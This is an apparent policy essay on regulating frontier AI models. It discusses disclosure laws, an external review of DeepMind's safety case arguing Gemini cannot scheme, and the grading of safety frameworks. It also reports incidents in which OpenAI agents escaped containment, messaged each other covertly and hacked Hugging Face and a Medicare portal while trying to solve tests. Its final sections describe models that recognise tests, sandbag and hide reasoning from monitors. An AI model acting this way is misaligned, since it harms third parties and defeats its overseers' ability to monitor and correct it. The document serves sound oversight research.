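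Since 2024 the results have been mixed. In February 2025 California settled with X Corp. and agreed not to enforce the disputed reporting requirements. A month later, a trial judge again blocked the children's law. But in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report and explain certain price increases. The court treated those reports as commercial speech, which has less protection. That decision helps the state, since a report on a model's dangers also concerns a product the company sells. A developer could respond, however, that predicting a catastrophe is more contentious than explaining a price.

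AI companies have begun to bring their own cases. In December 2025 xAI challenged a California law other than SB 53, which makes developers disclose information about their training data. xAI called that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This objection applies less to SB 53 because SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets.

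Whether a developer could object to a revision order would depend heavily on the order's wording. An agency that told the invented developer to add "we completed 20 of the 200 planned attempts" would be requiring a fact the company could hardly dispute. If the agency told the company to write that its model poses an unacceptable risk to the public, the company could object that it was being made to express the government's opinion. The agency could avoid that dispute by publishing the opinion under its own name.

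## What outside reviewers found in developers' safety documents

The verifiers that California plans to license would have to judge documents that few outsiders have examined closely. In April 2026 a team of reviewers published a detailed examination of one of them, Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it did not yet justify its main claim. DeepMind could easily fix some of the faults they found if an agency ordered it to, but others come from gaps in the science of testing AI models.

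### DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme

A model schemes if it covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind published the safety case in a May 2025 research paper. Its main claim is that the model, as used inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned (had the wrong aims). DeepMind therefore did not need to prove the harder claim that the model's aims were good.

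DeepMind first claims that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can ("stealth") and had a basic understanding of its own circumstances ("situational awareness"). DeepMind then claims that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities, because the model mostly did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

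How confident DeepMind can be that Gemini is safe depends heavily on the claim that a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm. Suppose DeepMind is 90% sure that Gemini lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness, and that the two judgements are independent. If severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind can be 99% sure that the model is safe, because both judgements would have to be wrong for it to be unsafe. If either ability is enough, DeepMind can be only 81% sure.

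### How the review worked

The reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce; City St George's, University of London; and SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They knew about safety engineering, AI governance and model testing, but some had never worked on a safety case.

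The reviewers used only published material. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the main claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The paper does not include a reply from DeepMind, which may have good answers to some of the criticisms.

The team followed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that Bloomfield helped to devise. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone. The team then wrote its own description of the system and the ways it could cause severe harm, and searched the argument for "defeaters", or reasons a step might fail. The reviewers deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that confirms their conclusion. This approach is good for finding weaknesses but doesn't produce a balanced verdict.

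### What was missing and what was weak

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, so some of their criticisms are rather harsh if it was only research.

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The safety case did not make clear whether the "model" included the tools, memory and other software around it, which could supply information or abilities that the model lacks on its own.

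The main claim is also broader than the argument for it. It covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but DeepMind argues only about harm through scheming. A model could cause a disaster without hiding anything, for example by introducing a serious error into important software.

DeepMind's argument that a model would need exceptional stealth depends on a comparison with human employees. It claims that employees under ordinary supervision "cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty software.

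DeepMind wrote "cannot", and the CrowdStrike case is enough to refute that, even if DeepMind replies that both cases were accidents and it had deliberate sabotage in mind. The Knight Capital case is weaker evidence because the loss is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion.

The test results were weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on one task, and only two of the five stealth tests gave the claim much support. DeepMind warned readers to take its human comparison scores "with a pinch of salt". The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini does badly on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

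Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters (reasons the safety case might fail), ten of which DeepMind had already identified. DeepMind still expected the safety case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers consider a safety case with such gaps incomplete and unable to support a deployment decision. They think the possible harm is serious enough to require the strictest standards of evidence, as harm that serious would for a car or an aircraft.

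The reviewers did not claim that Gemini was dangerous. They blamed the state of the field more than DeepMind, and praised the company for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests. A developer that published only a short summary would have given them much less to criticise, and they worry that criticism like theirs could discourage companies from publishing safety cases at all. A legal duty to file safety cases would largely solve that problem.

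### How the reviewers would run the next review

The reviewers recommend that developers state at the start which decision the safety case supports, which version of the system it covers, who will use that system and what would make the case invalid. They also recommend that developers identify the weakest parts of their argument and provide their hazard log.

Reviewers should work out for themselves how the system could cause harm before they read the developer's analysis, so that they notice what the developer has left out. Each reviewer should write down their views before discussing them with the others.

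The review should have several rounds. Most of the DeepMind team's concerns were already apparent, at least in outline, when it first read the safety case. With closer contact, the team could have rejected the safety case quickly and asked for the missing information before spending months on the details. British offshore regulators similarly send back a poor safety case within 15 days.

Barrett and colleagues say that a developer that has to keep some evidence secret should disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it where possible. Ideally, they would have reviewers run tests themselves too, but they do not consider access to the model essential. They also want the company, not named employees, to be the author of a safety case used for deployment, because this makes criticism less personal and the company is responsible for the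 decision anyway.

Two reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally by asking how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They found that this helped their own thinking but that the results were "not directly useful", so an agency with few staff could probably skip this step.

These findings come from a single review, by a team using a method that one of its members had helped create. An independent review of the same safety case by a second team would give a better idea of how much the findings depend on the reviewers.

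### Grading twelve safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are easier to compare than safety cases because many companies have published a framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something.

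The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI got 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that matched the highest score any company received on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median.

Governance had the most room for improvement, with a median score of 20% when the best available practices would score 75%. In risk analysis, the median was 17% and the best practices would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt existing governance methods, such as risk committees and internal audits, while good methods for analysing frontier AI risks may not exist yet. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

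The criteria are deliberately ambitious, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it does a third of what is necessary to be safe. Because the researchers graded only the published text, a careful company that writes little will score badly, and a company can score well by making promises it doesn't keep. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results.

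The grading also doesn't measure whether a company's rules are sensible. The researchers gave credit for defining a capability threshold even if it might be too high, so the absurd 90% threshold in the invented Californian example could have earned points.

Scores also depend on which documents a grader reads. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can at least check for favouritism.

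Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both made some commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear explanation. xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. DeepMind had given twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research, but the next version of its framework referred only to "historical rates". Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. SB 53 now requires large developers to justify material changes, but nobody has to accept the justification for a change to stand.

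The study's 2026 revision still scores Anthropic's framework from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The earlier versions included a commitment to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main argument for the change was that overall risk depends on every developer, and that it would fall behind if it slowed alone. The new version might get a lower score, but Anthropic explained its reasons at length, unlike xAI and DeepMind.

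The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which considered evidence up to 3 June, found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index uses different criteria and covers more than frameworks, so its grades can't show whether Anthropic's 34% has changed.

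### What safety engineers would expect

Supporters of AI safety cases often cite the method's use in older industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that experience in those industries doesn't support using safety cases for AI if developers leave out the techniques that engineers use there. This is a fair point, although the evidence that safety cases work even in older industries is thin.

Among other things, frontier AI lacks an agreed standard for how much safety evidence is enough. Carmakers can use an international standard, ISO 26262, to classify a hazard and determine how rigorously they must address it. Frontier developers' capability thresholds resemble these classifications, but each company writes its own. A reviewer can point out contradictions in a developer's argument but has little basis for demanding 200 tests instead of 100.

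British regulators expect companies to reduce a risk until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a model might cause human extinction, the risk seems infinitely severe, and even a tiny probability would then justify unlimited spending on safety. Feakins and colleagues think the British rule helps with this problem, but it is hard to see how, because a company can't judge what is disproportionate without putting some limit on the benefit.

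They also sketch a safety case for a model that might deceive its developers or help someone make weapons. The safety case covers decisions during development, tests before release and monitoring after release, so an agency could ask for evidence much earlier. But they drew the evidence from published research, not from one real model, and they concede that many quantitative methods from older industries will probably work poorly for AI.

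The reviewers object to turning the arguments in safety cases into fixed rules, because safety cases are supposed to let each developer make an argument suited to its own system. But an agency that orders revisions needs some fixed rules. It could require every safety case to define its terms, describe the system and disclose all relevant tests, while leaving the developer free to choose its argument.

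### Which faults could an order cure?

The reviewers found three kinds of fault in the safety documents: missing information, weak arguments, and claims that current science cannot support. An order to revise a document would affect each kind differently.

| Fault | Kind | What an order could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind did not define severe harm or explain who would use the model | Missing information | A complete description |
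| xAI and DeepMind weakened commitments without a clear explanation | Missing information | A list of changes with reasons |
| DeepMind claimed safety from all severe harm but argued only about scheming | Weak argument | A narrower claim or a fuller argument |
| Nine of eleven tests were variations on one task | Weak argument | More varied tests or a claim limited to that task |
| DeepMind inferred from test behaviour that Gemini lacked dangerous abilities in real use | Beyond present science | Withdrawal or weakening of the claim |

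Missing information is the easiest fault to correct if the company already has it. The hypothetical developer that stopped its tests after 20 of 200 attempts could add the number in a minute. But Barrett and colleagues did not know whether DeepMind had an unpublished hazard log or none. If it had none, an order would require it to do the analysis for the first time. A company that did this in two weeks to satisfy an agency could easily produce something as worthless as the Nimrod safety case.

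An agency can respond to a weak argument by identifying the step that fails and letting the developer either provide better evidence or narrow the claim. The reviewers suggested narrowing the claim as a possible remedy for four of the 20 defeaters. Narrowing a claim is quick and makes the document more accurate, but it can make it less useful. If DeepMind limited its claim to the model without tools, the safety case would no longer cover how employees use the model. The agency would therefore also have to require the safety case to cover the system as the company uses it.

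Setting a deadline cannot get developers to produce evidence that nobody knows how to collect. Barrett and colleagues note that systems capable of severe harm typically must be shown to have a failure probability of around one in a billion. If each test were an independent trial, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. Even if it could run that many, the result would apply only to situations like those in the tests. The tests also measure what a model does, whereas DeepMind's claim is about what the model can do.

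A developer might claim that a test is impossible when it is merely expensive. The agency could check whether a competitor already runs the test, and comparisons like the one by Stelling and colleagues would help. If no company can run it, the agency could still order the developer to state that its tests are only weak evidence of safety in real use. That would make the document honest, but it would not reduce the model's risk, and someone would still have to decide whether the company may use the model.

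## Review time and release cycles

The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took three months. Anthropic announced five models within 111 days in 2026: Fable 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. By comparison, HSE has 180 days to decide on a single production platform.

### Five models under review

Suppose Anthropic had to send each model's safety documents to an agency on the day it announced the model, and the agency had enough staff to start each review immediately. The table uses review periods from other industries and from a bill in Congress.

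| Length of each review | Where a similar period applies | Decision on Fable 5 | Most models under review at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | American AI Security Act (proposed) | 9 July 2026 | 3 |
| 90 days | New offshore safety cases in Australia | 7 September 2026 | 4 |
| 180 days | British production platforms | 6 December 2026 | 5 |
| 300 days | New kinds of drug in the US, after the filing period | 5 April 2027 | 5 |

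The agency could manage 30-day reviews. It would finish reviewing Fable 5 and Opus 5 before the next model arrived, and all three of the later reviews would be open together for only three days. With 90-day reviews, it would decide on Fable 5 six days after Anthropic announced Fable 5.1. With 300-day reviews, it would have all five models under review at once for more than six months. If Anthropic kept announcing a model every 28 days, its average in this period, the agency would eventually have about eleven under review at any time.

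If the agency had enough reviewers to handle overlapping reviews, each model would come out 90 days later, but the company would release new models as often as before. A single team reviewing one model at a time would finish the fifth 90-day review in September 2027.

The example is somewhat artificial, because a company that had to wait would probably submit its documents earlier or combine several models in one release. But it also leaves out some of the agency's work. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same day as Opus 5.5, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. An agency responsible for both companies would have received documents for three models on 22 September.

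### How long a model stays ahead

Companies have a commercial reason to resist long reviews, because they rarely keep a lead in capability for long. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Since another model overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the top model has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

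A 90-day review would therefore last longer than a company's typical lead over its competitors. The delay matters less if every competitor waits equally long, because the models still come out in the same order. A company would lose its lead if a foreign rival didn't need a review, or if the agency read another rival's documents faster.

The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would rise by about 11.5 points during a 300-day review, slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6) and its much stronger o3 (147.1). By the time the agency finished its opinion of a model, the best models would be that far ahead of the one it reviewed.

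### Documents and tests that go out of date

Even a quick review can become outdated, because the company may later change the model's tools, safeguards or users. The EU's Code requires updated reports after some of these changes. Suppose the invented developer completes all 200 attempts at its laboratory task and none succeed. A month later, it connects the model to software that searches and summarises scientific papers. The system card still describes the old tests accurately, but nobody knows whether the model with its new tool would help a novice.

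A test result can become outdated even if the company changes nothing. Testers usually limit how much computing power an AI agent may use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models but has no regulatory power, found that raising this limit changes how capable an agent appears. A customer who uses more computing power than the testers did might therefore get more out of the same model. A system card should at least state the limit, so that readers can tell when the result no longer applies.

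The tests also become less useful over time. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Models may also get a high score without doing what the testers intended. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

A law that named particular tests could be out of date before the legislature amended it. A better law would require adequate tests and let the agency update the list of tests. The US standards institute NIST launched a testbed with secret data in July, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but secrecy can't prevent a test from becoming too easy.

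### The attack on Hugging Face

A review before release comes too late if the model does harm during training or testing. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

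OpenAI intended many of the agents to work separately and without internet access. In May, some found ways to leave each other messages and get online. An internal team noticed both problems late that month, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the messages were. Staff repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. Within days the agents were communicating again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

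They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They were mainly looking for solutions to their test. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that they also had to show they had found it in the intended way.

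Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

METR and Redwood Research, a firm that studies how to control AI systems, published a separate 91-page analysis. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings in May and June.

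A review tied to public release would not have stopped this attack, because OpenAI had no plans to release the main model. A quarterly report on internal use, the default in California, might not have arrived in time either, because the agents first got online on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in. The tests also ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have, so even a perfect system card for a public product would not have described the system being tested.

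Government testers can cause similar harm. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and it later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had done this. A law that requires more tests before release should therefore also specify how companies and officials must contain the models they test.

In October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. One, according to ExecutiveGov, is to confirm that agents are contained before they resume work. OpenAI restarted its tests in July before it understood how the agents had escaped their limits, so following this practice might well have prevented the attack.

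### Reviewing fewer documents

An agency could review a company's safety framework instead of the documents for each model. One framework would have covered all five Anthropic models. But a company with an excellent framework can still write a misleading system card, as the hypothetical developer did when it left out the 180 missing attempts.

A government could also review the company and all its models at regular intervals. Anthropic's draft federal bill takes this approach, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each large developer and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. If reviews took place every six months, though, Anthropic could have released all five models between two reviews.

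Another option is to require a new report only after a material change. This saves work on minor updates, but someone has to define "material". If the definition depended on version numbers, companies would have a reason to call their next model 5.1 instead of 6. The agency could use triggers that are harder to manipulate, such as a certain amount of extra training, a new tool or the removal of a safeguard. It would still rely on companies to report these changes.

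The agency could also give a shorter review to a model that resembles one it has already assessed. Suppose Fable 5 and Opus 5 each get a full review of 90 days, while Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 get 30 days because officials only have to examine the differences. Fable 5.1 would arrive six days before the review of Fable 5 ended. The short review of Opus 5.5 would end on 22 October, the same day as the full review of Opus 5.

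In both cases, officials would compare the new model with one they hadn't finished assessing. A reduced review would save much work here only if they could complete a full review within 60 days, the time between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Any mistake in the first review could also carry over to every later review that relied on it.

An agency with too few staff to review everything has to prioritize. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models. That is a sensible way to look for new abilities, but it could miss a weaker model with poor safeguards.

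### Starting during training

The most capable models take months to train, and an agency could use this time for its review instead of waiting for a finished product. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed introducing government checks on training gradually. Companies would first notify the government of their largest planned training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment before each run, possibly as a safety case, and regulators might eventually have to approve the run. A separate decision on release could follow.

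Belfield argued that this would add little work because companies already plan such expensive projects carefully. He assumed that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. His estimate now looks too low if the checks include reinforcement learning. OpenAI began this kind of training for several research models in May and June 2026 alone, and one of them was the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

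Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before the company trains it. Belfield notes that governments often learn of a model's abilities only after training or even release. A safety document written before training is therefore partly a forecast, and officials would need to check it against results as training proceeds.

The law could require such checks at fixed points and whenever something unexpected happens, such as an agent getting internet access that it shouldn't have. This would have given OpenAI a reason to investigate in May. But officials would need continuous access to some of a company's most sensitive information, and an unnecessary pause could leave very expensive computers idle.

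### Deadlines and staged release

Whatever the agency reviews, the law must specify whether a late review blocks the model's release, as it does with drugs, or allows it, as under the American AI Security Act.

Political pressure can affect the deadline as much as the workload does. President Trump called off the first signing of his executive order in May, saying he didn't want a regulatory "blocker" to threaten the American lead over China (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The version he signed in June had the shorter 30-day limit.

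The time also adds up if several governments review the same model one after another. According to ITPro, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. If each country took 30 days, the second review would finish after 60. AISI and its American counterpart have already jointly assessed the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Joint reviews of American models would save time, but developers would have to trust both governments with their secrets.

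In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a few customers first and adds more as the review continues, which avoids an all-or-nothing deadline. According to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to release GPT-5.6 this way, with each customer approved individually. Customers on the first list gain an advantage over their competitors, so officials should have to publish how they choose them. Staging only delays the release unless the review continues after the first customers get access.

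### What a delay withholds

A delay also keeps people from using a better model. Critics of drug approval make the same complaint, but a patient waiting for a new drug may have no alternative, while most customers waiting for Fable 5.1 could keep using Fable 5. The loss is usually the difference in usefulness between the two models, which is large only when the new one can do something valuable that the old one can't.

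Delaying a model's release for review may also delay the discovery of security flaws. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that Mythos found them, but partners selected by Anthropic were using the model to find and fix flaws before its public release. Staged release allowed this work, which a ban on all use until the end of a review would have delayed.

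A long review might also prevent less harm than its supporters hope. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. In a 2026 comparison that covered only hacking, AISI found that two recent open-weight models were about as good as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If a ten-month review held back a closed model, hackers might be able to download an equally capable model before the review ended. But the review could lengthen the lag between closed and open-weight models if open-weight developers learn partly from closed ones.

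In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want governments to prepare for AI that automates AI research while delaying the spread of existing abilities as little as possible. They say any restrictions should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing even this work would outweigh the disadvantages. On this view, an agency should spend its time on the riskiest training and internal use, and let developers sell a modest update while officials read the documents.

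### Reviewers and their tools

Hiring enough reviewers is a smaller obstacle than the frequency of releases suggests. If five developers each announced a model every 28 days, an agency would receive about 66 models a year. The outside team that examined DeepMind's safety case needed roughly four person-months. At that rate, 22 full-time reviewers could handle all 66 models. The team assessed only one danger and used only published material, so a full review would take considerably more work. But an agency with three times as many reviewers would still be small by the FDA's standards.

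The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI already has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money, while its American counterpart has $10 million a year. The sums may cover different periods, but the difference is still very large. Skilled staff can evidently answer a narrow question quickly. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and its testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

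Building that ability takes longer. AISI spent two years developing its systems for testing models. It has published much of the software, so a new agency wouldn't have to start from nothing. But the agency would still have to compete with frontier developers for people who know how to use the software.

AI could also do some of the reading. AISI has released one tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did during a test and another that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. Within seconds, software could compare the invented developer's plan for 200 attempts with its log of 20. The danger is that officials will accept an AI summary without checking it, or use a model to review documents from the company that made it.

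When OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face attack, it used AI monitors to search its agents' recorded reasoning and found that complex cheating had become more common during training. But it had improved the monitors after learning what behaviour to look for. An agency using similar tools would have to look for new problems without that hindsight, and could search only the records the company gave it.

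## What a reviewer cannot see

Reviewers can miss a danger because the developer hasn't told them about it or because the developer doesn't know about it. In the invented case, the company knows that it stopped its laboratory tests after 20 of 200 attempts, so an official can find out by asking. But if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the company may believe its misleading results, and demanding more documents won't reveal the error.

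### What developers leave out

The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data in one sentence: OpenAI used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. An official could not tell from this whether the data included instructions for growing a virus.

OpenAI gives more detail about its internal use of Astra. Its monitoring system alerts staff who can stop the work, and the company paused any work that didn't meet its new safeguards. But the section on internal deployment doesn't give the number of alerts or their causes, so readers can't tell whether the monitoring caught anything.

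*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls the general pattern an "evidential inversion". In most machine learning research, researchers are expected to share more evidence for more important claims, but with frontier safety claims the reverse is often true. Anyone can usually get the code and test images behind an image recognition result. But when a developer reports that outside experts found its model gave no dangerous help with biological weapons, it almost never publishes the test protocol or its reasons for choosing the threshold.

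Some of this secrecy is justified, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may itself help someone build one. Other omissions protect trade secrets or spare the company embarrassment, and outsiders often can't tell which reason applies. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that Anthropic redacted key sections of its risk report on Mythos Preview, even though they consider that release the most cooperative example of disclosure so far.

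### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California), it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

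After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched the records of billions of training and evaluation runs. By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare incident. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff there saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.

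For about 54 days, OpenAI had the evidence but hadn't noticed it. If an Australian official had asked in July about unauthorised access to government websites, the company could truthfully have said it knew of none. For the next 29 days, an Australian official could have learned of the access by asking, but none had any reason to ask. The message then took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

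OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first. Even after the checking, its notice wasn't fully reliable. OpenAI's email said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, and officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister on 18 September. OpenAI later said the model had accessed credentials, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The company may have learned this only after sending the email, but the minister's advisers had little other information to rely on.

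### What the rapid review recommended

The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, and said they would welcome a legal duty. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the most important recommendation on disclosure, "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. The government plans to legislate a duty to report incidents and have a new regulator enforce it.

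A reporting deadline would have to be fairly short to make a difference. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have met a limit of 30 days from discovery with a day to spare, but missed one of 15 days, as in California, or 72 hours, as in New York. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a company no reason to look for incidents, because it never applies if the company finds nothing. The law should therefore also require monitoring. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told parliament that the company now watches its models during tests and gets an alert if they use the internet unexpectedly. He said this had allowed it to tell New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

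The review also recommended exploring protections for developers that report incidents and near misses. Australia already has "limited use" rules in cybersecurity, and a parliamentary committee wants to extend them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that these rules restrict how the government can use voluntarily disclosed information in enforcement against the company. Without them, a company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible. But if the protection is too broad, a reckless company could avoid punishment by reporting what it did. A sensible compromise would protect the report but let officials use evidence they find independently.

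The government has not released the review's findings. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The public therefore can't check whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

### When a model recognises a test

Developers usually test how a model behaves by putting it in invented situations, which often look artificial. A password may be suspiciously easy to find, or the task may turn out to be impossible. A model that notices such clues may behave differently than it would with a real customer, even if nobody trained it to. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

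Apollo Research found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length, the trade site Forkast reports. This makes good results harder to interpret, though Astra may not have behaved differently in all those samples. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 41% of tests, the developer will see violations in 5.9% of them. If the next version recognises 90%, the developer will see violations in only 1%. The developer could then honestly report a large improvement even though the model's behaviour in real use hadn't changed.

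OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra reports results from a test that OpenAI built, informed by the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra did it 0% of the time. Astra may well be better behaved, since OpenAI worked on this problem, but a reviewer can't tell from the 0% result alone whether Astra also recognised that it was being tested.

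Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should take the findings on test awareness into account. OpenAI added these caveats voluntarily, and an agency could reasonably order a developer that had left them out to add them.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other software to search this text for signs of misconduct. For instance, a model might write that it will skip the rest of the work because the grader checks only the last line. But the written reasoning may not include everything that influences the answer, and a model may become less likely to write down anything incriminating.

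OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and includes less incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately perform badly in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being caught. OpenAI saw no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary text.

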